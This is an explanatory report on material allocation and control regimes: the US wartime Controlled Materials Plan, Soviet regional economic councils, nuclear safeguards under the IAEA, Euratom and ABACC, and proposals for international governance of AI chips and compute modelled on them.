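This procedure suited "A" products, such as tanks and their specially made parts, because their makers usually worked for one agency. A manufacturer of bolts or electric motors might sell small quantities to hundreds of customers and would have had to collect a ticket from each. The Board listed such goods as "B" products and gave their makers allotments directly.

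The War Production Board's official instructions, *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), describe the division of metal among agencies as centralised and the distribution below them as decentralised. The Board set the totals and made sure that no agency exceeded its allotment. The Army decided how to divide its steel between tanks and trucks, and the tank maker decided how much each supplier received. In terms of delegation theory, the Board let well-informed but biased agencies decide, and capped the total they could take. An agency that used too much metal in one programme had less for its others.

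The Board also stopped ranking orders for the three metals. Gropman (1996) explains in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that every programme the Requirements Committee had approved was equally entitled to its metal. The armed services considered some of their programmes more important than others, and landing craft became especially urgent before the invasion of France. But they now had to express such preferences mainly by dividing their own allotments.

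Dividing the metals did not solve the shortage of components. A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait for valves. Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, had joined the Board when Eberstadt did, and his job was to manage production schedules. The two men's responsibilities overlapped, and Wilson won the resulting contest for control of the Board's industry divisions. Nelson dismissed Eberstadt in February 1943, before the Controlled Materials Plan took effect.

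Wilson's staff collected delivery schedules for the scarcest parts and moved orders from overloaded factories to idle ones. For some military programmes they also tried to trace each part to the ship or tank that would use it. They simplified that procedure in February 1944 because the paperwork had made it unworkable.

### Overstated needs and lost allotments

Agencies knew that the Board would cut their requests, so they asked for too much. Officials also had a habit of ordering too many spare parts and asking for metal too early. In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies together requested 19.599 million short tons of carbon steel, against an expected supply of 15.376 million:

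19.599 ÷ 15.376 ≈ 1.275, or 27.5 per cent more than the supply

The Board cut the requests for steel by 2.7 million tons and allotted 16.898 million, about 86 per cent of the amount requested. (Landon-Lane and Rockoff give 16.898 million in their text but 16.699 million in their table, which doesn't affect the argument.) Even after the cut, the Board had promised about 10 per cent more steel than it expected the mills to produce.

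| Metal, fourth quarter of 1943 | Requested | Expected supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to prime contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.599 | 15.376 | 16.898 | 15.890 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.944 | 2.409 | 2.607 | 2.417 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450.4 | 345.0 | 363.8 | 331.0 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803.4 | 782.5 | 728.0 | 685.7 |

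Most of the excess allotments never reached the mills. The agencies passed on only 15.890 million tons of their carbon steel, and some of that probably went unused further down the chain. Officials called this "allotment attrition". The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) explains that an agency might find its chosen factories short of workers or equipment, or the military might cancel a product after the Board had allotted metal for it. A contractor might also fail to pass on its surplus. The Board deliberately allotted too much to allow for these losses.

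Landon-Lane and Rockoff think attrition shows that the tickets were not worth much. If metal had been desperately scarce, firms would have used every ticket they could get. Some may have held back allotments as an emergency reserve, but that is the only usual explanation consistent with a shortage. The production figures support their view. American copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminium output in October. Both then fell because orders had fallen, although the mills could have made more.

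The Board also had trouble enforcing its cuts. The Aircraft Resources Control Office in Dayton, Ohio, which distributed metal to aircraft makers, apparently kept what the same post-war study called a "double set of books". As Landon-Lane and Rockoff read that account, the office overstated its need for certain aluminium parts. The Board allotted less than the office said it needed, so the office should have cut its aircraft programme, but for about two quarters it did not. The criminal penalties did little to prevent such exaggeration by a government office that the Board relied on to run the system.

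### Did the plan raise production?

For decades most historians credited the Controlled Materials Plan with rescuing American war production. The most influential was Eliot Janeway, who wrote in 1951 that the plan had flooded the fighting fronts with firepower. He noted that munitions output nearly doubled, from just over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Rockoff himself had accepted this view in a 1984 book.

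Janeway compares annual totals, and so credits the plan with growth that occurred in early 1943, before the plan was running. Landon-Lane and Rockoff used the Board's monthly index of munitions output, which had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. The economist Simon Kuznets separately estimated that war output grew by only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of that year.

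They then tested for structural breaks, dates when a series starts to grow at a different rate. In their main test, they compared the average monthly change before and after each possible date and selected the date with the sharpest contrast. This test requires stronger evidence than a test of a single date chosen in advance, because a search through many dates will turn up some contrast by chance. It can detect only one break at a time, so they split the war into two overlapping periods and checked the results with another method that allows several breaks.

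Total munitions output grew by about 0.65 index points a month until January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and then by 4.35 points a month until December 1943, after which it fell by 0.77 points a month. If the plan had transformed production, growth should have accelerated in the spring or summer of 1943, but the tests found no acceleration then. Separate tests of 1942 and 1943 found faster growth only in ammunition, starting in February 1943, before even the plan's trial period. Growth in gun production slowed from January 1943.

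Landon-Lane and Rockoff also ran a regression to test whether output grew faster under the plan after allowing for the number of unemployed workers, since it is easier to expand when idle people are available. They estimated that the plan added 1.16 percentage points to monthly growth, but the statistics they report imply a 95 per cent range of roughly −4.5 to +6.8 points, so the true effect could have been zero or large in either direction. They stopped at the month of peak output to avoid blaming the plan for later cuts in orders, which left only a few months of data under the compulsory plan.

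Businesses could have changed their behaviour as soon as the Board announced the plan in November 1942. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think this is unlikely, because the Board had little credibility by then. *Business Week* put the word "final" in quotation marks when it reported the latest plan. Firms that did expect strict rationing also had a reason to hoard metal before it began.

The plan might instead have helped keep production high once it had risen. They reply that factories with trained workers and reliable suppliers could keep producing as long as orders came in. That is plausible, but the break tests cannot show what would have happened without the plan. An index of total output also cannot show whether the right weapons arrived at the right time. It adds guns, ships and aircraft at fixed prices, so an escort ship the Navy needed at once counts as much as an identical ship it did not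 need until the following year.

They also checked whether the plan saved metal or labour. Munitions output per ton of steel rose somewhat in late 1943, but it had risen similarly before. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of work rose about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its first peak later that year. They treat this as the most the plan could have contributed, and attribute most of the increase to long production runs, in which workers got better at building the same ship.

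The evidence is strong enough to reject Janeway's claim that the plan caused the 1943 surge, but it does not show that the plan was useless. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue instead that new factories took time to build and that generous contracts drew in firms and workers, like the gold rush of 1849. The military had also begun to accept lower targets before the plan started. The Army cut its 1942 supply programme from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November. *Full Tide of War* argues that no system of controls could have worked without such cuts. Deciding how much to attempt may therefore have mattered more than deciding how to divide the metal.

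Both sides in this dispute sometimes call the plan central planning, though Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that it was less centralised than the Production Requirements Plan before it. The Board controlled fewer materials and left most decisions about particular firms to the agencies and contractors. Gropman notes that the plan still required thousands of people and a great deal of time.

### Simpler controls in 1944

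The Board found that it was spending most of its effort on very little metal. In the last quarter of 1943, 15 per cent of the applications for steel accounted for 90 per cent of the steel requested. The remaining applications were, on average, for about a fiftieth as much steel each.

During 1944 the Board cut the number of applications under the plan from 210,000 a year to 120,000, and its field offices handled more than 60,000 of those. The figures come from a report in which the Board praises its own administration throughout, and they do not show whether local officials made better decisions.

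By the second quarter of 1944, metal was no longer the main limit on production. The War Production Board met all military and essential export requests in full that quarter, and shortages of workers and components held back output instead. In September the armed services returned more than 300,000 tons of their steel allotments for the following quarter, and the Board set up a reserve for civilian goods.

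Officials released very little of it. The fighting in Europe was harder than the military had expected, military orders rose again, and in December the Board capped most non-military production. The Board could tighten its controls again quickly because it had relaxed them without abolishing the plan.

### Ratings today

The Controlled Materials Plan ended with the war, but Congress gave the president new powers over priorities and allocation in the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Commerce Department uses them for most industrial goods through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs DPAS and also licenses exports of AI chips. Other departments have their own systems for goods such as food, energy and medical supplies.

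DPAS has two ratings, DO and DX. A supplier that cannot meet all its delivery dates must put DX orders ahead of DO orders, and both ahead of unrated ones. The Commerce Department has delegated the power to issue ratings for approved programmes to the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy, and to the General Services Administration, which buys goods for much of the government. Other agencies need the Commerce Department's permission. For military programmes, only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve the higher DX rating.

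Contractors still pass ratings down the supply chain, as they did in 1941. They must use the rating they received and may apply it only to the quantities they need to fill the order. These rules and the limits on who can approve a DX rating make it harder for ratings to inflate. The regulations still allow the government to allocate materials, but a rating alone gives a buyer a place in the queue, not a fixed share of the supply.

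## Soviet regional economic councils, 1957–1965

Soviet planners allotted thousands of goods for decades, in peace as well as war, whereas the War Production Board allotted three metals for about two years. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party, transferred most of Soviet industry from ministries in Moscow to 105 regional economic councils (*sovnarkhozy*). His successors restored the ministries in 1965. Economists can therefore compare the same regions under both arrangements, although Moscow never gave the councils much power over investment or supplies.

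### Ministries in Moscow

After the first five-year plan began in 1928, one ministry or department ran each branch of industry across the whole country. The coal ministry ran mines thousands of kilometres apart but had no authority over a machinery factory next door to one of them.

Each ministry tried to rely on its own factories. The CIA's *Developments in the Organization and Planning of Soviet Industry* (1961) describes neighbouring factories that had to send the simplest transactions through Moscow because they belonged to different ministries. Ministries also shipped goods long distances between their own plants and duplicated one another's facilities. *The CPSU and the Sovnarkhoz Reform* (Ha, 1996) quotes similar complaints from regional party secretaries, the most powerful officials in their regions. The secretary in Dnepropetrovsk, Ukraine, said fifteen local machine-building factories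 got parts from other regions that neighbouring factories could have made. Officials had also changed one local train factory's production plan more than 14 times.

The Supreme Soviet of the USSR's *Law on Further Improving the Organization of Management of Industry and Construction* (1957) abolished 25 ministries on the grounds that a few ministries could not efficiently manage more than 200,000 industrial enterprises and 100,000 construction projects from the capital.

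Khrushchev also had a political motive. After Stalin died in 1953, most of the leadership agreed that the ministries had become cumbersome but disagreed about who should gain from a reform. Georgy Malenkov, whose support came from the state bureaucracy and industrial managers, wanted to give more authority to lower levels of that bureaucracy. Khrushchev wanted the party to take a larger part in running industry. Gorlov (2022) argues in *Political Reasons for the Decision on Economic Reform in 1957* that Khrushchev needed the support of the regional party secretaries, and that the reform made them economic as well as political leaders. Malenkov and his allies opposed the reform, and Khrushchev defeated them in June 1957, days before the councils began work on 1 July. Ha thinks this struggle explains why Khrushchev prepared the reform so hastily and left many details open.

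### What the councils could decide

By 1961 the councils' enterprises produced about 72 per cent of Soviet industrial output. Each council answered to the government of its republic, one of the fifteen that made up the Soviet Union. The republic could revoke a council's decisions, and the national government could suspend them. Ha and the CIA describe how little a council could decide by itself:

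| Decision | What a council could do | What higher authorities kept |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Approve projects below 1 million roubles; in some branches, move money between projects | Large projects; most spending on energy, metals and defence; transfers between branches |
| Supplies | Allocate goods both made and used in its own region | Allocation of other goods; changes to established supply arrangements |
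| Wages | Apply national rates | Wage rates and managers' bonuses |
| Prices | Set some detailed prices | General price policy |

Gosplan, the state planning committee, was originally supposed to handle 1,000 goods and the councils 5,000. Instead, the central supply plan grew from about 6,000 goods in 1958 to more than 14,000 in 1961, by the CIA's count. Factory managers had little more choice than before over what to make, which inputs to use or how much to invest, and CIA analysts described the new system as "centralization along territorial lines".

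The councils nevertheless had some real authority over decisions they had no formal right to make. Gosplan could order a region to send machine parts to a factory 1,000 kilometres away, but local officials ran the factory that made the parts and the depot that stored them.

### Localism

Regional officials used this power to favour their own regions, a practice that Soviet leaders called "localism". They moved materials from projects that served several regions to purely local ones, and more deliveries to other regions failed. *M-form hierarchy with poorly-diversified divisions* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2011) uses declassified Soviet records to show that investment made without Moscow's approval doubled after the reform. The paper does not give the amounts, so it is unclear what share of all investment this was. In 1960 Tataria refused to work with Bashkiria on oil fields along their border,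 which raised Bashkiria's extraction costs.

Some localism was self-defence, because a region that made its own parts depended less on supplies from other regions. Ha explains that a party secretary who sent materials elsewhere might miss his own region's targets, but one who kept them risked criticism for putting local interests first. Even before the councils opened, the secretary in Stalingrad wanted to mine local iron ore and take over the oil districts of neighbouring Astrakhan.

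The ministries had also tried to be self-sufficient. Markevich and Zhuravskaya presume that the ministries did each other less harm, because each controlled more of its own supply chain, but did not measure this. The CIA concluded that losses from the regions' self-sufficiency had offset the gains from ending the ministries' self-sufficiency. Some councils had developed local industries that made no economic sense in such a small area.

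### Penalties, coordinating bodies and larger councils

Moscow first tried punishment. From April 1958, officials who missed deliveries to other regions without a valid reason risked fines of up to three months' pay, and repeat offenders risked prosecution. Later that year Moscow set rules for spending on offices and sports buildings, and in 1959 it listed 250 priority projects and barred anyone from diverting their resources.

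Markevich and Zhuravskaya describe these measures as largely unsuccessful. The CIA thought that the campaigns against localism had probably also discouraged the local initiative that the reform was meant to encourage.

Moscow then added layers of coordination. In mid-1960, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan each got a republic-wide council that could suspend the decisions of the regional councils below it. Uzbekistan merged its five councils into one. In May 1961, planners divided most of the country into 17 large economic regions and planned a coordinating council for all but one of them. These councils could study problems and make recommendations but not give orders.

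In September 1962 Khrushchev enlarged the councils, so that a typical one covered several neighbouring regions. A council responsible for both sides of an oil field would itself bear the loss if the two sides failed to cooperate. But it would also supervise more factories, and its officials would probably know less about each one.

In late 1962 Khrushchev split the party organisation in more than half of Russia's regions into separate industrial and agricultural committees. The existing party secretaries lost much of their economic power but kept their seats on the party's Central Committee. Khrushchev's loss of their support helped Leonid Brezhnev to overthrow him in October 1964. Brezhnev reunited the party committees within days, and in September 1965 the new leadership abolished the regional economic councils and brought back the ministries.

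### Testing the effect on growth

Some economists attribute the rapid growth of China's relatively self-sufficient provinces to the kind of regional comparison that Maskin, Qian and Xu studied. But a regional leader can also improve his ranking by harming other regions, such as by withholding supplies from them. Markevich and Zhuravskaya therefore expected the reform to help regions with a broad mix of industries and to harm specialised ones, which depended more on their neighbours.

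The study covers 85 Russian regions from 1951 to 1967, before, during and after the reform. Because boundary changes left gaps, it has 1,225 observations, each for one region in one year. Information on what happened to 237 regional leaders comes from party records, and industrial growth figures come from official yearbooks. The yearbooks exaggerated growth, but Moscow had no other figures when it judged its officials.

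The economists measured diversification from the share of a region's workers in each of 34 sectors, *s*:

diversification = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₄²)

A region with its workers spread evenly over all 34 sectors would score about 0.97. If 40 per cent worked in one sector and the rest were spread evenly, the score would be about 0.83. Actual scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, with an average of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.023.

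They first checked whether Moscow rewarded regional leaders for industrial growth. They scored each leader 1 for a year with a promotion, −1 for a year with a demotion and 0 for a year with neither, and allowed for age, time in office and political connections. During the reform, an extra 4 percentage points of industrial growth (one standard deviation) raised the score by about 0.04. In other years growth had no clear effect. Using the region's rank in growth instead gave a similar but statistically weaker result.

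Markevich and Zhuravskaya conclude that the extra growth raised the chance of promotion by five percentage points and cut the chance of demotion by five. That seems too large, because the score combines promotions and demotions, so a change of 0.04 means the two effects add up to about four percentage points. This is still substantial, since only about 5 per cent of leaders were promoted and about 6 per cent demoted in a typical year. Connections mattered more. Having previously worked with the country's leader raised a secretary's score by about 0.17 over the whole period.

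They then compared growth across regions and found that, during the reform, a region one standard deviation more diversified grew about half a percentage point a year faster, relative to the usual difference between the regions. This added up to 3.2 percentage points over the whole reform. Official industrial growth averaged almost 10 per cent a year, so the difference was noticeable but modest.

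This estimate is fairly strong because it compares regions within the same year, so a national investment cut that affected all regions equally would not distort it. The economists also adjusted for lasting differences between regions and for separate trends in eight large parts of Russia, and the result held when they left out any single region. The estimate could still mislead if some other change between 1958 and 1964 favoured diversified regions. It also does not show how often leaders deliberately hurt their neighbours, since ordinary delivery failures would hurt a specialised region too.

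Markevich and Zhuravskaya's estimate of the reform's average effect is less reliable. The councils replaced the ministries everywhere at about the same time, so the researchers had no Russian regions without the reform to use as a comparison. They had to compare the reform years with other years and assume that growth would otherwise have followed a steady trend. Anything else that affected growth in those years could look like an effect of the reform.

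The reform's estimated effect also depends on whether the party split is taken into account. If the split is ignored, the reform appears to have cut growth in a region of average diversification by about half a percentage point a year. If it is included, the reform's effect is close to zero, while the split itself was associated with growth about 2.6 points lower. On this second estimate, the councils helped 45 per cent of regions and harmed the rest.

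Personal ties between regional secretaries may have reduced the harm. Many had met at the Higher Party School in Moscow, which taught mostly ideology. Diversification had a clear effect only in regions whose leaders had not attended the school. Markevich and Zhuravskaya suggest that former students cooperated more, but the difference between the two groups of regions was not statistically significant.

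Specialised Soviet regions fared worse under the reform. A regional computing authority would usually be in a similar position, because its data centres need chips, and sometimes electricity, from elsewhere.

### Did the councils have to fail?

In *Khrushchev's Perestroika*, the historian Ko describes the reform as a serious attempt to make planning more efficient and rejects the view that localism doomed the councils. He argues that the reform's end was neither inevitable nor proof that the socialist economy was unworkable. Other scholars think power was returning to Moscow as early as 1960, but Ko uses archives from Dnepropetrovsk to show that the council there kept expanding its staff, structure and work until it was dissolved.

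The timing supports a political explanation for the abolition of the councils. Khrushchev's successors were already planning to restore the ministries in October 1964, the month they removed him. The councils had originally given party secretaries more power, but Khrushchev later lost their support by splitting the party. In 1961, the CIA thought Soviet leaders were reasonably satisfied with the territorial system despite its faults. Soviet leaders had also kept the ministries for decades despite similar faults.

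Ko's evidence about staff is less persuasive, because an office can add staff when its problems grow. Dnepropetrovsk was also a major industrial region, and smaller councils may have fared worse. Localism was a real problem that penalties had not solved, and it gave opponents of the councils a good argument. But Moscow had enlarged the councils only two years before Khrushchev fell, and the party split disrupted the regions almost immediately after the enlargement. Moscow therefore never found out whether larger councils would have worked.

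### More discretion for enterprises

The new prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, restored the old system but also proposed, in September 1965, giving factory managers more freedom. Pravda, the party newspaper, had opened a public debate on this three years earlier with an article by the economist Evsei Liberman, who wanted planners to rely more on profit.

According to Baydakov and Mau's *Three attempts at market reform of the Soviet economy*, Kosygin cut the number of central targets to between a quarter and a third of the previous total. The main target had been gross output, which a factory could meet by making goods nobody wanted. Planners now set targets for sales instead. The CIA's *Reform of Soviet Industrial Management* says the government intended to introduce the changes for enterprises between 1966 and 1968.

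Enterprises could also keep part of their profits in incentive funds. According to a Soviet text reproduced in *Liberman Reforms*, the size of a fund depended on sales or profit, and on whether the factory had made the planned mix of key products. A manager could therefore increase the fund by selling more, but not by dropping an important product that made little money.

These rights were largely formal. The centre still decided most of what a factory produced, where its materials came from and what its products cost. Managers also needed central approval to spend the incentive funds, because the economy had too few goods to match the money. A factory might earn enough to build flats for its workers but still need an official to allot the bricks. Even with these restrictions, the funds worsened shortages by adding to demand.

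The economy grew by 3.5 to 5.5 per cent a year during the next five-year plan, and Baydakov and Mau treat this growth as an early success for the reform. The ministries returned at the same time as the new incentives were introduced, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from the incentives. The government soon rolled back the enterprise reform. Brezhnev feared that even limited economic freedom would lead to chaos, and many ministers, especially those in charge of military industry, opposed the changes. Kosygin blamed Gosplan and the Ministry of Finance for ruining the reform.

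## Nuclear material and the proposals modelled on it

Governments that control nuclear material fear that a few kilograms, which can be enough for a bomb, will reach the wrong people, whereas wartime and Soviet planners mainly feared shortages. The most important materials are plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Since 1945 governments have argued over who should own this fissile material and who should check on its owners. Many proposals for international control of AI chips borrow from the resulting arrangements.

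### Who owned the material

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The State Department asked a group of advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how to stop other countries from building them. The advisers thought that inspection would fail if governments kept their own enrichment plants, because a government could order its engineers to deceive the inspectors. They proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

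Bernard Baruch, who had earlier wanted one powerful bureau to run American war production, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. His version added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the new system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and would not give up its veto. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

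The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the sole owner of fissile material. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the material and decided which researchers could use it. Congress loosened this monopoly in 1954 by letting companies own and run reactors under licence, but they had to lease the fuel from the government. In 1964 Congress let them own the fuel as well, and the commission phased out its leases for power-reactor fuel by 1973.

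The government had given up ownership of the fuel, so electric utilities could now buy and sell it, and the government no longer had to pay for their stocks. But it kept most of its control, since an owner still needed a licence to possess the material and had to account for it.

### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 with far less power than Baruch's authority would have had. It runs no reactors or enrichment plants. It promotes nuclear energy and applies safeguards, which use accounting, inspection and surveillance to verify that nuclear material stays in declared use. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1965 safeguards system, which the Agency extended in 1966 and 1968. These rules covered particular plants and materials that a state had agreed to place under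 safeguards.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, went further. Every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must place all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. The state sets up a national accounting system and declares its material and the design of each plant.
2. The state and the IAEA divide the plants into areas where they can measure everything that enters and leaves.
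3. Plant operators record each receipt, shipment and loss, and the state passes the figures to the IAEA.
4. Operators periodically take a physical inventory. Inspectors count and weigh items, measure their radiation and send samples to the IAEA's own laboratory.
5. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has opened a store or moved fuel.
6. The IAEA compares the books with the measurements and asks the state to explain any discrepancy. If it finds a violation, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

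The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb after allowing for waste in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so critics think the limit is too high for a country with skilled designers.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships out 290, including measured waste. According to its books, 60 kilograms should remain, but the physical inventory comes to 57.

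material unaccounted for = 50 + 300 − 290 − 57 = 3 kg

Three missing kilograms do not prove theft, because scales are imperfect and plutonium sticks to pipes. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 kilograms, or 1 per cent of receipts. If inspectors investigate any loss above 4.9 kilograms, errors alone will cause a false alarm in about 5 per cent of years. If somebody removes 8 kilograms, this test will detect it about 85 per cent of the time.

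Accounting is much less effective in a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year, the same 1 per cent error is 80 kilograms. Inspectors would have to set the alarm at about 132 kilograms, and they would notice a theft of 8 kilograms only about 6 per cent of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. At such plants the IAEA therefore relies more on frequent inventories, cameras, seals and inspectors who stay on site.

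### Euratom's inspectors and supply agency

Six European countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community, Euratom, in the same year as the IAEA. Its treaty comes closer to Baruch's idea of international ownership. Civilian fissile material in the member countries legally belongs to the Community, but whoever lawfully possesses it has an unlimited right to use it, which for a utility is very much like owning the fuel.

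Euratom also created a Supply Agency, which has the first option on nuclear material produced in the Community and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. In practice, utilities negotiate the contracts with suppliers and the agency signs them. In 1971 the European Court of Justice rejected France's argument that this monopoly had lapsed. The agency has sometimes used its power. In the 1990s it worried that Europe would come to depend on cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union, so it imposed a condition that kept such uranium out of a German utility's contract, and European courts upheld the condition.

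Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission and can enter civilian nuclear sites at any time. The Commission can also punish a company directly, with measures ranging from a warning to the removal of its nuclear material. The IAEA cannot punish companies directly.

When Euratom's members without nuclear weapons prepared to join the NPT, they did not want IAEA inspectors as well as Euratom's. The Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom would leave allies inspecting one another. Under an agreement signed in 1973 and in force from 1977, Euratom would do the accounting and inspection, and the IAEA would verify its findings.

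Euratom and the IAEA then disagreed for years about what verifying meant. Euratom wanted IAEA officials mostly to observe European inspectors at work, while the IAEA wanted to make its own measurements. Both could therefore send people to count the same fuel, and plant operators had to accommodate them all. In 1992 the two bodies agreed on a "new partnership approach", under which one inspector could do a job for both and they would share cameras, instruments, laboratories and training.

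The IAEA still reaches its own conclusion about each country. It makes some measurements itself and checks that it can trust the shared equipment. If it only read Euratom's reports, it could not detect errors in them or tell if several European governments wanted to hide the same thing. Countries outside Europe rely on the IAEA's conclusion and have no say over whom Euratom employs.

### Argentina and Brazil

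In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were both outside the NPT, and each had an enrichment plant that no international inspector visited. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 the two governments created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's plants.

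This gives the inspectors a good reason to be thorough, since each country would be the first to suffer if the other built a bomb. This incentive would not help if both governments wanted to hide something from the rest of the world. An agreement that the two countries signed with ABACC and the IAEA therefore lets the IAEA verify the material independently. It came into force in 1994, before either country had joined the NPT.

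Inspection can also threaten commercial secrets. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it wanted to protect their design. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let it check the uranium without a full view of the centrifuges. An operator of AI data centres might similarly demand that inspectors not see its customers' data.

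### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was a member of the NPT. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material where it was supposed to be. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered much more intrusive inspections. These uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at sites Iraq had never declared and partly in buildings at Tuwaitha not on the inspectors' route. Iraq had also started an emergency project in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel under safeguards, but the war interrupted it.

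The accounts covered only what Iraq declared, so more accurate scales would not have exposed the secret plants. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and asked states to submit the designs of new plants before building them. The agency also made more use of satellite photographs, intelligence from member states and cloth swabs that pick up traces of uranium.

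In 1997 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an Additional Protocol to safeguards agreements. States that accept it must declare more of their activities, including centrifuge manufacturing, and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. It remains voluntary, and Argentina and Brazil have not signed it.

### An AI agency and a chip agreement

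In 2023 academics, companies, the Pope and the UN secretary-general called for an AI version of the IAEA, mostly without saying how it would work. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, gives a detailed design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help poorer countries use AI. It could grow out of the government institutes that already test AI models. Inspection of the largest data centres would come last. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its standard inspection agreement took thirteen years.

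A "Secure Chips Agreement" would play the part of the NPT. The NPT bars members from exporting nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards, and the chip agreement would bar them from exporting large quantities of the latest AI chips to states that did not meet the new agency's standards. Belfield would build it in stages:

- Each chip gets a unique identity number in a registry. Reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one.
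- Each company that handles a chip signs for it. If the chip goes missing, the last holder on record is responsible, and auditors make random checks.
- The chips come with security features, for example to confirm their location.
- Members stop supplying countries that remain outside the agency.

Belfield thinks controlling AI chips could be easier than controlling nuclear exports. Each kind of nuclear equipment that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip. Countries with strict rules would also have a reason to stop others from becoming "compute havens", where developers could escape regulation as companies escape tax.

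Some critics say that AI can't be inspected like uranium because it is software. Belfield replies that training a leading model requires enormous physical machines. Other critics say that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and Belfield hopes that tests of new models will settle this. He concedes that export limits encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and that states such as Saudi Arabia might resent a system that allows only some countries to have the technology.

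A more serious weakness is that Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the NPT together, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agency without China could still decide who receives American chips, but could not inspect Chinese data centres. "Chips for Peace", published by the legal research organisation LawAI, also proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead.

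### Certifying the regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. The idea comes largely from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits each country's aviation regulator. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country does not meet ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

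In the AI version, members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made with the help of AI, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. A country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. A country without the expertise to monitor its companies could ask the international organisation to do it.

Trager and colleagues chose this design partly to protect secrets. States have apparently used the IAEA to learn about other countries' nuclear technology, and governments with leading AI companies may not want foreign inspectors inside them. But an auditor who looks only at the regulator depends on that regulator's honesty, so a government that was hiding a training run could pass the audit. Euratom wanted the IAEA to have a similar role. The import ban would also be hard to apply, because a customs officer can't tell from a car which AI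 system helped to design it. Trager and colleagues limit the proposal to civilian AI because they expect military agreements to take longer.

### The 2025 draft treaty

Other proposals would limit the amount of training itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. A much more detailed draft came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits:

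| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prior approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored sites |

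Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect few private individuals. It follows from the training limits. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years. Eight such clusters working together could reach 10<sup>24</sup> in three months. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a building or a fast connection.

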